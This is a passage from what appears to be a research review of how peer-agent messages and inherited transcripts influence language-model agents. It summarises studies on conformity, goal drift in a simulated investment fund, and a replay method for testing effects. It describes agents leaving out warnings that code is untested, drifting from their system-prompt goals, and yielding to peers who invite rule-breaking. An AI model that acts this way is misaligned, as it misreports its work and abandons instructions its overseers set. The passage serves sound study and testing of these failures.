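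On geometry problems, the speaker made little difference. Accuracy fell by 37% after the assistant's mistakes and by 39% after the user's. On coding problems, it fell more after the user's mistakes (45%) than after the assistant's (36%), but that comparison was between five earlier assistant turns and a single suggestion from the user. For each model, Nam and colleagues had also chosen 50 problems that it had failed on its first try. The figures therefore describe problems at the edge of a model's ability, and the drop might be quite different on problems it normally solves.

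Seven smaller open-weight models answered multiple-choice questions, and they differed in which speaker influenced them more. The researchers measured how many of the wrong answers on a graduate-level science test repeated the mistake in the prompt. For Qwen2.5-3B, 89% did after one suggestion from the user, compared with 75% after ten earlier replies of its own. For Gemma-2-9B, 56% did after the user's suggestion, compared with 70% after only two earlier replies of its own.

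Repeating a mistake more often generally lowered accuracy further. In three of the small models, accuracy fell by 10–42% after one earlier mistake and by 24–62% after five. A model's accuracy on a question without the earlier mistake was only weakly related to its accuracy with it. This fits poorly with the belief model, in which a stronger starting tendency should take more examples to overcome.

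Correct examples also had an effect. Nam and colleagues gave the three large models working solutions to five coding problems and asked for 50 more attempts at each. After five earlier replies with the same solution, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote one identical program all 50 times on three of the problems. Without the example, it had written 13, 3 and 27 different programs for them. But on another problem, the number of different programs rose from 8 to 16 with the example.

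The narrowing also appeared with open-ended questions from real users. On one set, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average of 49 different answers in 50 attempts. When the prompt included one of its answers as the user's suggestion, the average fell to 28. When the answer appeared as an earlier reply instead, the average fell to 34 after two repetitions and to 8 after five. GPT-4.1 hardly changed in any of these conditions. Accurate notes, like those in the coding team, could likewise narrow what an agent does.

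Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a much bigger difference between speakers. He placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own turn, and tested whether 14 open-weight models without built-in reasoning still reached the right answer. He defined the blind spot as the share of accuracy a model loses when the error moves from the user's message to its own turn. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message and 28% of those in its own turn has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot across the 14 models was 64.5%.

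In Tsui's test, the model had to continue the message that contained the error, while in the *Pigeonholing* tests it started a new reply. A model in the middle of its own answer may be particularly unlikely to correct an error in it. Tsui points out that his design can't separate the effect of who wrote the text from the effect of where it appears. A message from another agent is always finished when the model reads it, so the *Pigeonholing* results are the better guide to how models respond to peers.

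### From a user's suggestion to a peer's message

The *Pigeonholing* results concern messages from users, so they don't necessarily apply to peers, even though peer messages often arrive under the user tag. A user who writes "I think the correct answer is" proposes an answer to the question the model has to answer, while a peer's note reports on another job and contains no request for agreement. Post-training also gives models reasons to go along with users, because models have to follow users' instructions and users' approval often shaped the training.

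*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that agreement with the user and deference to a cited source depend on different directions in a model's internal activity. In four model families, removing the direction for cited sources reduced agreement with a wrong source in a retrieved document by 22.5–31.2 percentage points. Removing the direction for user agreement had a smaller effect. A peer message that arrives as a tool result or a pasted document may therefore affect a model more like a cited source than like a user's opinion.

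A few experiments do label text as another agent's. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a model a question, passages with the evidence it needed, and a draft answer from another model. They selected questions that the receiving model got right on its own and the draft got wrong, and changed only the description of the draft's source. The table shows how often the receiving model gave up its correct answer.

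| Source of the wrong draft | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No draft shown | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0% |
| "A teammate" | 26.6% | 15.6% | 4.3% |
| "An unverified tool" | 25.0% | 12.5% | 4.3% |
| No source given | 28.1% | 15.6% | 8.6% |

None of the differences between labels was statistically significant. With only 64 to 70 questions per model, this alone would be weak evidence that labels don't matter, but for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, further tests showed that most of the differences were smaller than 5 percentage points. The draft's content mattered a great deal. In a wider check of 82 cases where a draft had overturned a correct answer, the model adopted the draft's specific wrong answer in 77.

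In one case, DeepSeek-V3.2 had to decide which of two film directors was from the United States. In its written reasoning, it cited the right evidence and noted that the teammate "oddly picks" the wrong director, but it then chose the same director for consistency.

Gong and colleagues attributed the draft only to outside sources. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, compared a model's own answer with one attributed to another model. Google's Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then received advice supposedly from another model and chose again. It changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the prompt hid its first answer and in 13.1% when the prompt showed it. When the prompt attributed the first answer to another model, the effect disappeared (31.3% with the answer hidden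 and 33.2% with it shown).

Together, the two studies suggest that it matters much more whether the words are the model's own than whether another speaker is a teammate or a tool. Labels that imply expertise may be an exception. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), models moved toward a wrong multiple-choice answer more often when the prompt attributed it to an expert than when it attributed it to a majority.

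A model's own words don't always count for more, however. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied debates in which an agent sees its previous answer and a peer's, and then answers again. They assume that an agent holds a certain amount of belief in each possible answer, and that every answer it sees adds to that belief. The amount added depends on whether the prompt attributes the answer to the agent itself or to a peer. When the two answers differ,

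P(adopts peer's answer) − P(keeps own answer) = [(belief in peer's answer − belief in own answer) + (peer weight − self weight)] / total belief after the update

Suppose an agent starts with 3 units of belief in its own answer and 2 in the peer's. If its own answer adds 1 unit and the peer's adds 3, the totals are 4 and 5, and the agent has a 5/9, or 56%, chance of switching. If both answers add 1 unit, the totals are 4 and 3, and the chance is 43%.

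Choi and colleagues isolated the effect of the labels by repeating the debates without indicating which answer was whose. The comparison showed that models gave more weight to the peer's answer than to their own in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test. The largest gap was on medical questions. With labels, Qwen-32B adopted the peer's answer 80% of the time and kept its own 19% of the time. Without them, the figures were 51% and 49%. The labels affected Qwen-7B less in debates with four disagreeing peers than in debates with one.

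Choi and colleagues told the agents to consider the other opinions and give an updated response, which may explain part of the peers' influence. Even so, the result shows that a peer's message can influence a model more than the model's own words do.

In all these experiments with labeled sources, the model is shown answers to a question that it also has to answer. None tests whether a model picks up a habit from a peer's messages about other tasks. The closest evidence is still Liu and colleagues' finding that harmful advice affected Gemini 3.1 Pro more when it appeared as earlier assistant answers than when it appeared as documents.

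### The coding team with a source weight

The belief model can include the speaker if we add a source weight, *w*, defined as the number of own-voice examples that one peer message is worth. N peer messages then count as *w*N examples. Without steering, the formula becomes

log-odds = *b* + γ(*w*N)^(1−α)

and the crossing point is the old one divided by *w*. If a peer's message counts for a quarter of an own-voice example, the agent with the 2% baseline needs about 75 notes instead of 19. The table keeps the earlier values for the team, with γ at 0.5 and α at 0.3.

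| Source weight | Notes needed to reach the crossing point | Omits warning after 40 notes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 19 | 94% |
| 1/2 | 38 | 54% |
| 1/4 | 75 | 20% |
| 1/10 | 188 | 7% |
| 0 | never | 2% |

The weight of 1/4 is an assumption. Nobody has measured *w* for a team like this, and the experiments above don't settle whether it is below 1. In the table, for a team that posts forty notes a morning, a weight of 1/4 delays the crossing point from the first morning to the second. It doesn't make the notes harmless, because by the end of the first morning the agent still omits its warning in 20% of runs, ten times its baseline.

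The result also depends on how we define the weight. Here, four peer messages have the same effect as one own-voice example, which is equivalent to lowering γ from 0.5 to about 0.19. If we instead cut γ to a quarter of its value, the agent would need more than four times as many notes, about 136, because of the evidence discount.

The agent's own notes still count in full. At a weight of 1/4, forty notes from colleagues count as ten examples. Nine brief notes posted by the agent itself after trivial jobs would bring the total to 19, enough to reach the crossing point that same morning. A colleague's words could also count in full if they reach the agent under the assistant tag, as can happen when one agent continues another's transcript.

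A developer could measure *w* by presenting the same notes once in the agent's own turns and once as messages from peers, then dividing the first crossing point by the second. The result would apply only to the model, message format and kind of habit tested. The differences between Qwen releases and the effect of an empty reasoning block suggest that the developer would need to measure *w* again after an update to the model or its template.

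## How to test whether peer messages act as examples

Suppose the coding agent omits its warning more often after forty short notes from other agents. The notes may be acting as examples, but there are at least four other possible explanations, and they predict different results when someone edits the notes.

The notes may change the model's behavior because they contain information. If so, a plain statement of the same facts should have the same effect. The notes may also work as an implied instruction, since a channel full of two-word reports suggests that reports there should be short. A single clear note should then have nearly as much effect as forty. If the cause is conformity, the effect should depend on how many colleagues posted the notes and should weaken when the notes are unsigned. The notes may also matter only because they lengthen the prompt, which could reduce the system prompt's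 influence. Any other text of the same length would then have the same effect.

If peer messages act as examples, their effect depends on the pattern they share. The effect should grow as more messages are added, reverse when the messages show the opposite habit, and persist when the senders' names are removed. Several causes can operate at once, so a test has to measure how much each contributes.

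### Fading attention

The idea that a system prompt loses influence comes from work on older chatbots. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, a Meta model from 2023, talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." At each round, they replaced the incoming message with a fixed question and used a short program to score how well the answer followed the system prompt. On average across 200 conversations, the chatbot gradually stopped following its system prompt.

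In one attention head of a smaller model, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed almost constant while the chatbot wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. Li and colleagues say this shows only that attention to the system prompt and adherence to it decline together. Forcing the chatbot to attend more to the system prompt did make it follow the prompt better, but that would probably help no matter what had caused the chatbot to drift from the prompt.

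Fading attention also fails to explain why the chatbot gradually adopted its partner's instruction, which it had never seen, from the partner's messages. A chatbot that merely lost track of an instruction to speak French should go back to English. It would have no reason to become joyful because its partner's system prompt asked for joy. Demonstration and conformity both predict this adoption. After testing a partner with no system prompt, the researchers concluded that the partner's instruction had not caused the original drift, so drifting from its own instruction and adopting its partner's may be separate effects.

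### Changes that happen without peers

An agent that answers a question twice may change its answer for reasons unrelated to its peers. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five copies of GPT-4o separately answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each copy answered again under three conditions, which gave 5,200 cases per condition. The copies changed their answers in 37.0% of cases when they reconsidered alone, 46.9% when they saw the others' answers, and 50.6% when they also saw the others' reasoning.

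Without the first condition, a researcher might attribute the whole 46.9% to the peers. The 37.0% is a share of all cases, so it doesn't mean that self-reflection explains 37% of the changes. Of the changes that followed the peers' answers, 55.1% were in cases where the copy also changed its answer when alone, though not always to the same one. In cases where the copy kept its answer when alone, it switched to a peer's answer 29.3% of the time after seeing the peers' answers. Hao and colleagues call this strict conformity, but the label describes only a pattern of responses, and the copy may have switched because it took the peers' answers as evidence.

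How often a model changes its answer without peers also depends on the wording of the request. On another test, three identical calls disagreed in 22.4% of comparisons, even at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. When the prompt included the model's previous answer, asking it to answer again changed 8.8% of answers, and asking it to reconsider changed 16.7%. Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1% of its answers when it reconsidered alone but only 47.8% after it saw its peers' answers. A fair comparison therefore needs the same closing request in every condition and must allow for the possibility that peer messages may make a model change its answers less often.

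Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, added a control for the amount of text. Teams of ten copies of a small model worked on hard problems over three rounds. Depending on the condition, each agent read its teammates' reasoning, reasoning about unrelated problems, or only its own previous answer. On the arithmetic problems, teams of Ministral-3-8B got 48.3% right when the agents saw only their own answers, 31.3% with unrelated reasoning and 20.7% with their teammates' reasoning. So accuracy was 27.6 points lower when agents read their teammates' reasoning, and 17 points lower even when the extra text had nothing to do with the problem.

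Teams of Qwen2.5-7B, however, did best with the unrelated reasoning (63.2%, against 61.0% alone and 58.8% with their teammates' reasoning). Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that the unrelated text may have supplied useful calculation steps or formats, in which case the control text would itself have acted as a set of demonstrations. It was also shorter than the real messages, with about 11,100 prompt tokens per problem for Qwen compared with 15,800.

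### Taking away the speaker

Conformity requires someone to conform to, so one way to measure it is to remove the speaker and keep the message. Hu and Qu (2026) did this in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* with six open-weight models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, read inserted text, and answered again. In the main conditions, the text was six lines that all asserted the same wrong answer.

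| Text between the two answers | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| An answer option that does not exist | 15.2% |
| A wrong answer, no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same answer from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| The same answer from named peers in a conversational style | 66.8% |
| The same answer from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

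Most of what a benchmark would count as conformity therefore remained when the assertion was not attributed to anyone. Attributing it to an expert panel added 12.9 points to the effect of the bare assertion, while attributing it to numbered people reduced the effect. In a separate test on two of the models, introducing the lines as an unrelated random string lowered the rate from 97.0% to 52.0%. Hu and Qu suggest that the models treat a repeated assertion as evidence and give it more weight when the context looks more like evidence.

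Hu and Qu also varied the number of lines and the number of speakers separately. One line without a speaker overturned 91.6% of correct answers, while six identical lines without a speaker overturned 74.7%. With named speakers, the rate rose from 51.3% for one speaker to 62.7% for six. Hu and Qu suspect that a block of identical lines starts to look like interference. A test that adds more messages from more colleagues changes both the number of lines and the number of speakers, which can have opposite effects.

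The authority behind a norm seems to matter less than one might expect. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), eight models followed a stated norm in 80–88% of cases, and the rate did not rise steadily with authority. A casual remark from a few people worked about as well as an order from top management. This is evidence that the models were not simply obeying rank, but an agent could still read any stated norm as an implied instruction.

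All the experiments on answers share a problem, which *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) describes. When a question has a correct answer, other agents' opinions are also evidence about it, so a model that agrees with them may be following their example or using that evidence. A habit such as leaving out a warning is easier to interpret. If a model reads a colleague's note about a spelling correction and then fails to warn that its payment code is untested, the note gave it no evidence about whether anyone had tested the code.

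### The replay procedure

A developer can test a real system by saving the prompts it produces, changing only the peer messages, and running the agent again from the same point. The developer first chooses one behavior to measure and a rule for scoring it. For the coding agent, the behavior could be whether its report on the payment code says the change is untested. The saved prompt should include everything the agent had when it wrote the report, such as its system prompt, tool results and earlier turns.

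The table lists six versions of each saved prompt, with invented rates for the first four. The effect is deliberately much smaller than in the earlier examples.

| Version | What stands in place of the peer messages | Omits warning |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Nothing | 2% |
| Filler | Neutral text of the same length | 3% |
| Summary | The same facts in plain prose | 4% |
| Original | The notes as the colleagues posted them | 8% |
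| Reversed | The same notes, each with a warning added | |
| Own-voice | The original notes in the agent's own turns | |

The notes raise the omission rate by six points. One point comes from length (filler minus empty), one from information (summary minus filler) and four from the form of the messages (original minus summary). These subtractions separate the effects only if the developer pads the summary with neutral text to the length of the original notes. Otherwise the summary differs from the filler in both length and information.

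The last two versions help explain the four points. The table below shows the change from the empty version that each explanation predicts if it is the only cause. A "full" rise is as large as the rise with the original notes.

| Explanation | Filler | Summary | Reversed | Own-voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading attention | Full rise | Full rise | Full rise | Full rise |
| New information | No rise | Full rise | Depends on the facts | Full rise |
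| Implied instruction | No rise | Little or none | No rise, or a fall | Smaller rise |
| Conformity | No rise | Little or none | No rise, or a fall | Smaller rise |
| Demonstration | No rise | Little or none | No rise, or a fall | Full rise or more |

This table predicts the same results for implied instruction and conformity, so the developer needs further tests to tell them apart. The developer can vary the number of notes, say 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40, adding filler to keep the length constant. An instruction or a fact should have most of its effect after the first clear note, while demonstrations should keep adding to the log-odds. The developer can also keep forty notes and vary how many colleagues appear to have written them, which should matter mainly for conformity.

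The developer can also give the agent an unrelated task after the same notes, such as answering a customer's question about a refund, and check whether it leaves out a caveat it normally gives. Facts about the code can't easily explain that omission. If the agent still includes the caveat, the notes may still have acted as examples, because the agent may have learned a habit that it applies only to code.

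In the closest published example of this procedure, *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) saved the prompts from repeated two-player games in which the players exchanged a message before each move. They then recalculated the probability of each move under seven versions of the latest message. They measured how often a player would be expected to switch between the two available moves from one round to the next.

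For Qwen 2.5 7B, the partner's real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. The reduction was only 4.4 points when the prompt presented the same message as the player's own. Unrelated filler reduced switching by 7.4 points, but the same filler formatted as a partner's message increased it by 8.2 points. The choice of filler can therefore change the sign of the result, so a developer should try more than one kind, including filler formatted as an ordinary note.

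### How many runs it takes

The number of runs depends on the two rates that the developer wants to tell apart. A standard approximation is

runs per version ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two true rates. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling 2% from 8% (empty and original) takes about 203 independent runs per version. Telling 4% from 8% (summary and original) takes about 549, because the number of runs depends on the square of the difference.

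The one-point differences would take far more runs to detect, about 3,800 per version to compare empty with filler and about 5,300 to compare filler with summary. With 549 runs per version, or about 3,300 for all six, the developer could show that the form of the notes matters but couldn't reliably separate the effect of length from that of information. A difference as large as the one originally given for the coding team, 5% versus 40%, would take only about 20 runs per version to detect.

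A low baseline also makes it hard to detect a decrease caused by the reversed notes. If they halved the omission rate from 2% to 1%, the developer would need about 2,300 runs per version to measure the change. A behavior that the agent shows in 20% or 30% of runs without any messages leaves more room to see a decrease as well as an increase.

When the model chooses between a few fixed options and its probabilities are available, a tester can read the probability of each option from a single call instead of sampling many runs. Lorè and colleagues did this for moves in a game, and Hu and Qu did it for multiple-choice answers. This is harder when the model writes a free-form report.

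### How the test can mislead

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but replays of one transcript share a job, code and history, so they tend to have similar results. Suppose the developer replays each of 55 transcripts ten times, and the correlation between replays of a transcript is 0.2. The 550 runs then contain about as much information as 196 independent runs (550/(1 + 9 × 0.2)). To match 549 independent runs, the developer would need to replay about 154 transcripts ten times each, for a total of 1,540 runs.

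Using the same transcripts for every version recovers part of this loss, because each version then gets the same mix of hard and easy jobs. The margin of error still has to account for the grouping, since replaying a single transcript 549 times would give a precise result for that transcript but very little information about others. Hao and colleagues calculated their margin of error by resampling whole questions, and Lorè and colleagues by resampling whole games.

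Restarting an agent can also change what it does. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which tests diagnoses of agent failures, therefore compares each changed action with a placebo that replays the agent's original action from the same point. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) includes unedited replays because its model can respond differently to an identical prompt even at temperature 0. For the coding team, the developer should run the original version again alongside the others, because the agent's behavior in the first run is a poor comparison, particularly if the provider has since changed the model.

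A summary can lose facts, and the developer would then wrongly attribute the effect of losing them to the form of the notes. Agents often drop details when they combine messages. In *AgentCollabBench*, Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues (2026) planted an identifier in one agent's message and followed it through a team. Agents that had to merge several inputs lost it 1.6 to 5 times as often per step as agents in a simple chain.

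A summary is especially likely to lose facts that nobody stated. Forty notes without a warning suggest that the team doesn't expect warnings, but a summary that lists forty finished jobs may not suggest this. The developer could write a second summary that includes the sentence "None of the notes mentioned testing." If the omission rate then rose from 4% to 8%, what the original notes implied would explain their effect, with no need to assume that they acted as examples.

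Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave more carefully. This matters most when some versions look more artificial than others, as a block of neutral filler in a work channel might, because the resulting difference in behavior would look like an effect of the messages. Hu and Qu accept that their models may have recognized a test, but doubt that this was the main cause of their results, since a wrong answer had a similar effect when it appeared in a corrupted log or a retrieved document. Starting from real prompts reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

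Scoring can also produce false effects. When Bertalanič and Fortuna limited replies to 350 tokens in debates on multiple-choice questions, 82.2% of the Ministral agents' final-round replies contained no readable answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the gap between debate and working alone shrank from 26.3 points to 3.3. The share of agents that matched the majority's answer rose from 19.5% to 80.5%, because many of the unreadable replies had been following the majority. A length limit could similarly cut off a warning that the coding agent puts at the end of a long report, making it look as if the agent had omitted the warning.

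Even the empty version may not show the agent's trained behavior, because the saved prompt still contains any brief notes the agent posted while copying its colleagues. Lorè and colleagues found a similar gap in Granite 3.3 8B: allowing messages throughout a game reduced switching by 73.5 points, but removing only the latest message from saved histories made almost no difference. The developer can add a version without the agent's own notes, or rerun the whole morning with an empty channel.

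The hardest problem is that the four-point difference between the summary and the original still combines the effects of demonstration, conformity and implied instruction. Removing the colleagues' names, as Hu and Qu removed their speakers, gives an estimate of how much of the difference depends on a visible speaker. The own-voice version is less decisive than the table of predictions suggests. Models are sometimes influenced more by a peer's words than by their own, so a smaller effect in that version wouldn't rule out demonstration.

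*Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) goes further and examines the receiving agent's internal activity. It first reruns the agent with the task and earlier conversation fixed to measure the effect of one message, then tests whether replacing selected internal activity reproduces that effect. This could show which parts of the network carry the influence, but more work would be needed to establish whether those parts represent an example, a norm or a colleague's opinion. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) similarly says that deleting messages shows their effect on a decision but does not identify a unique reasoning process behind it.

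That paper also sets a useful standard for calling an effect real. Deleting the messages must cut the rate of the behavior by at least half, and the 95% intervals for the two rates must not overlap. With 549 independent runs per version, a drop from 8% to 4% would be a borderline case. A developer who only wants to know whether to rewrite the notes can act on a result that meets this standard without knowing how much of the effect comes from the messages acting as examples.

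### Ready-made measures

Some benchmarks already provide scores for how peers affect an agent. The best known of those in *AgentCollabBench* for this purpose is the Instruction Decay Rate. Mazumder and colleagues put a rule in an agent's system prompt and had its peers invite it to break the rule, first mildly and then more strongly. The score is

Instruction Decay Rate = turns that break the rule / all turns scored under the rule

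The measure ranged from 0.9% for Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B to 10.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. Despite its name, it doesn't record when violations occur, so an agent that breaks the rule early can have the same score as one that gives in slowly. It also has no baseline without peers, so an agent that would break the rule anyway looks the same as one that its peers persuaded.

The invitations combine permission, social pressure and perhaps example, so you can't tell from a high score which of these worked. A language model decides which turns count as violations. In a check of 182 turns against human labels, one such judge missed 19 violations and reported four that the human annotator did not. Errors on that scale could hide a behavior shift of a few percentage points.

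The same benchmark's Consensus Pollution Rate, the share of responses that treat a planted false statement as true, ranged from 17.7% to 40.3%. This rate mostly measures the spread of information, because an agent that believes a peer's false report may not have copied any of the peer's behavior.

Bertalanič and Fortuna's "modal sycophancy rate" measures how often an agent adopts the most common answer among its peers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate reached 85.5% on multiple-choice questions, compared with 25.4% when the peers' reasoning concerned unrelated problems, which is about chance with four options. But 87.2% of the agents on a typical team already agreed before reading anything from each other. Copies of one model can reach the same answer without communicating, so a high rate of agreement is weak evidence that they influenced each other.

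Strict conformity and Hu and Qu's comparison with a speaker-free message are better designed because both include a baseline, but they measure whether a model adopts answers, not habits. To measure a habit, a developer could adapt the Instruction Decay Rate. The adapted test would keep the rule and the judge, replace the invitations with ordinary notes that leave out the warning, and run the same tasks with an empty channel for comparison.

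## When one agent continues another agent's transcript

When one agent takes over another's work, its prompt can include the full transcript of that work, rather than just a colleague's note of a line or two. Researchers reproduce this with context conditioning, in which they start a model from a transcript that another agent or the researchers themselves produced. If the first agent strayed from its instructions, they can check whether the second does too.

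Much of this work concerns goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from the goal set in its system prompt.

### A simulated investment fund

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave each agent a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Every simulated quarter, the agent received money and used its tools to buy and sell stocks. Some stocks served the goal, while others served a competing goal, such as profit. News articles and emails from stakeholders argued for the competing goal but never ordered the agent to adopt it.

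This pressure alone caused almost no drift when the system prompt firmly told the agents to ignore everything except their goal. The agents did worse when the system prompt told them to switch goals partway through. They had to maximize profit until the fund reached $5 billion, then minimize emissions and sell their high-emission stocks. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku drifted substantially, and drifted more after a longer first phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted, even after 64 quarters.

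Arike and colleagues scored two kinds of failure. Drift through action measures how far the share of available money that an agent puts into the right stocks drops from a baseline run. If the share is 80% in the baseline and 60% in the test, the score is 0.2. Drift through inaction measures how much more of the portfolio stays in the old stocks than in the baseline run. Drift through inaction was consistently larger.

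To find the cause, the researchers edited the history of the first phase. They first replaced it with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most of the drift disappeared, so the system prompt's distance from the agent's decisions could not explain much of it. In another version, they kept the user's messages but replaced everything the agent had written with a meaningless sentence. An agent that copied this sentence could not trade and would get the maximum drift score. Scores rose as the number of meaningless replies grew, and the models that had drifted most in the original runs tended to be the most affected. But most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the result only suggestive.

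They report a more informative test in an appendix. After the first phase, they removed the history from the agent's prompt but kept the system prompt and the portfolio. Drift no longer grew with the length of the first phase. Something in the transcript must therefore have caused that growth, but this test can't show whether it was the agent's own past actions or something else the agent had read.

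Arike and colleagues also swapped histories between models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first phase than from its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had not drifted through action in any of 240 runs, sometimes did so when it continued from GPT-4o mini's. Most individual differences were not statistically significant. Taking the tests together, the researchers concluded that drift came mainly from pattern-matching, a tendency to repeat the kind of behavior already in the prompt.

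### Newer models after a handover

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, gave newer models the same simulation. The goal was now to maximize profit, and the messages pushed toward lower emissions. At each step, they calculated drift from what the fund held:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that serve the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget

When all the money is invested, the score is the share in the wrong stocks, so a fund entirely in profitable stocks scores 0 and one entirely in low-emission stocks scores 1. Unlike the earlier measure, this score returns to 0 if an agent corrects its course.

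The researchers ran each trading experiment with ten random seeds. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed essentially no drift when working alone for 30 steps. The researchers then took one 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had each newer model continue it for ten steps under the same pressure. The table shows the results of this test and two others.

| Model | After taking over from GPT-4o-mini | New goal after pursuing the opposite one | Follows system prompt over user |
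|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Stays on goal | Adopts it | Always |
| GPT-5-mini | Stays on goal | Adopts it | Always |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | Names the goal, pursues it incompletely | Adopts it | More often than without reasoning |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Some drift | Fails to adopt it | Rarely |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Names the goal, pursues it incompletely | Adopts it | Rarely |
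| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopts the drift | Adopts it | Rarely |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopts the drift | Fails to adopt it | Third most often |

Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved even further from the goal after they took over. Most models' results varied considerably from run to run.

The researchers also tried a handover after a change of goal. GPT-4o-mini spent 16 or 32 steps minimizing emissions, as instructed, and was then supposed to maximize profit for ten steps. A newer model then took over. When the emissions phase lasted 16 steps, GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently reached zero drift within ten steps, but when it lasted 32, only GPT-5.1 did. GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently resisted drift across the trading handovers.

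In the goal reversal test, each model continued its own history. After it had maximized profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote the original system prompt to make minimizing emissions the goal, without adding a message to announce the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximizing profit. In one run, the reasoning version of Claude wrote that it had been doing the opposite of its mandate and decided to sell its high-emission stocks immediately.

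Obedience to the system prompt over the user was a poor predictor of resistance to drift from an inherited transcript. To test whether the two were linked, Menon and colleagues put a user message with the opposite goal directly after the system prompt. The two GPT-5 models followed the system prompt in every run, which fits their resistance elsewhere. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often but drifted readily after a handover, while the Gemini models rarely followed it yet adopted the reversed goal without difficulty.

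The effect was weaker in a second setting, an emergency room where the agent orders a queue of patients. The system prompt told it to put insured patients first, and the messages pushed it to order them by medical need. Drift was the share of insured-uninsured pairs in the wrong order. With two patients of each kind there are four such pairs, so a queue with two in the wrong order would score 0.5. The researchers used only five seeds in this setting. After a handover under pressure, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift. After a handover that followed a change of goal, only Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully.

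### Imitation or an inherited portfolio

The newer models may have imitated GPT-4o-mini's purchases, but they also inherited the stocks it had bought. After the 32-step phase, they consistently put new money into profitable stocks, as instructed, but failed to sell the old low-emission ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the system prompt explicitly told the agents to reallocate existing investments. It looks more like inertia than imitation, since the models' new purchases favored profit while GPT-4o-mini's had favored low emissions.

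A model can get a high drift score just by keeping the stocks it inherited. Suppose GPT-4o-mini invested 42 equal quarterly budgets in low-emission stocks, and prices never changed. A new model that invests the next ten budgets correctly but sells nothing ends with a drift of 42/52, or 0.81. Qwen3-235B showed the same reluctance to sell in a run without a handover. It correctly noted that the profit phase had begun and called two of its holdings prime candidates for sale, but it kept them, reasoning that nobody had explicitly told it to sell.

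Inertia explains the first handover less well. If a model invested new money correctly and only neglected to sell, its score would fall a little each quarter. The scores of Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally rose, so those models must have been investing new money badly too. The standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 also made active purchases after the goal reversal. In one transcript, it planned to split its entire new budget between two oil companies, although the system prompt told it to minimize emissions.

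Even these purchases may have a cause other than imitation. The outside pressure continued after the handover, and the simulation sends praise once an agent has drifted. A model that takes over from GPT-4o-mini therefore reads praise for the new direction, which a model that never drifts on its own would not receive. So the newer models' good record under pressure without praise doesn't show that they would have ignored it. After one handover, Qwen3-235B cited the fund's growing reputation and the positive recognition of its standards, which suggests that the praise had some influence. Approval from peers in a real team could have the same effect.

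The handover under pressure also used only one drifting run, so the ten continuations by each model are weak evidence about other transcripts. A handover from a GPT-4o-mini run that had stayed on goal would have shown how much of the shift comes from taking over any transcript.

The emergency-room results are consistent with a large role for inertia. Doctors keep removing patients from the queue, so an inherited mistake disappears within a few steps, whereas a bad investment remains until someone sells it. Menon and colleagues suggest instead that sorting a queue is simpler than trading, and that the difference in run length or the models' own values may have played a part. A direct test would keep the portfolio but remove the transcript, as Arike and colleagues did with older models. The newer study did not include a comparable test.

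### Errors in a model's own history

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of an inherited portfolio by using a much simpler task. The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In every turn, the user named a word and the model added that word's number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied the share that were wrong.

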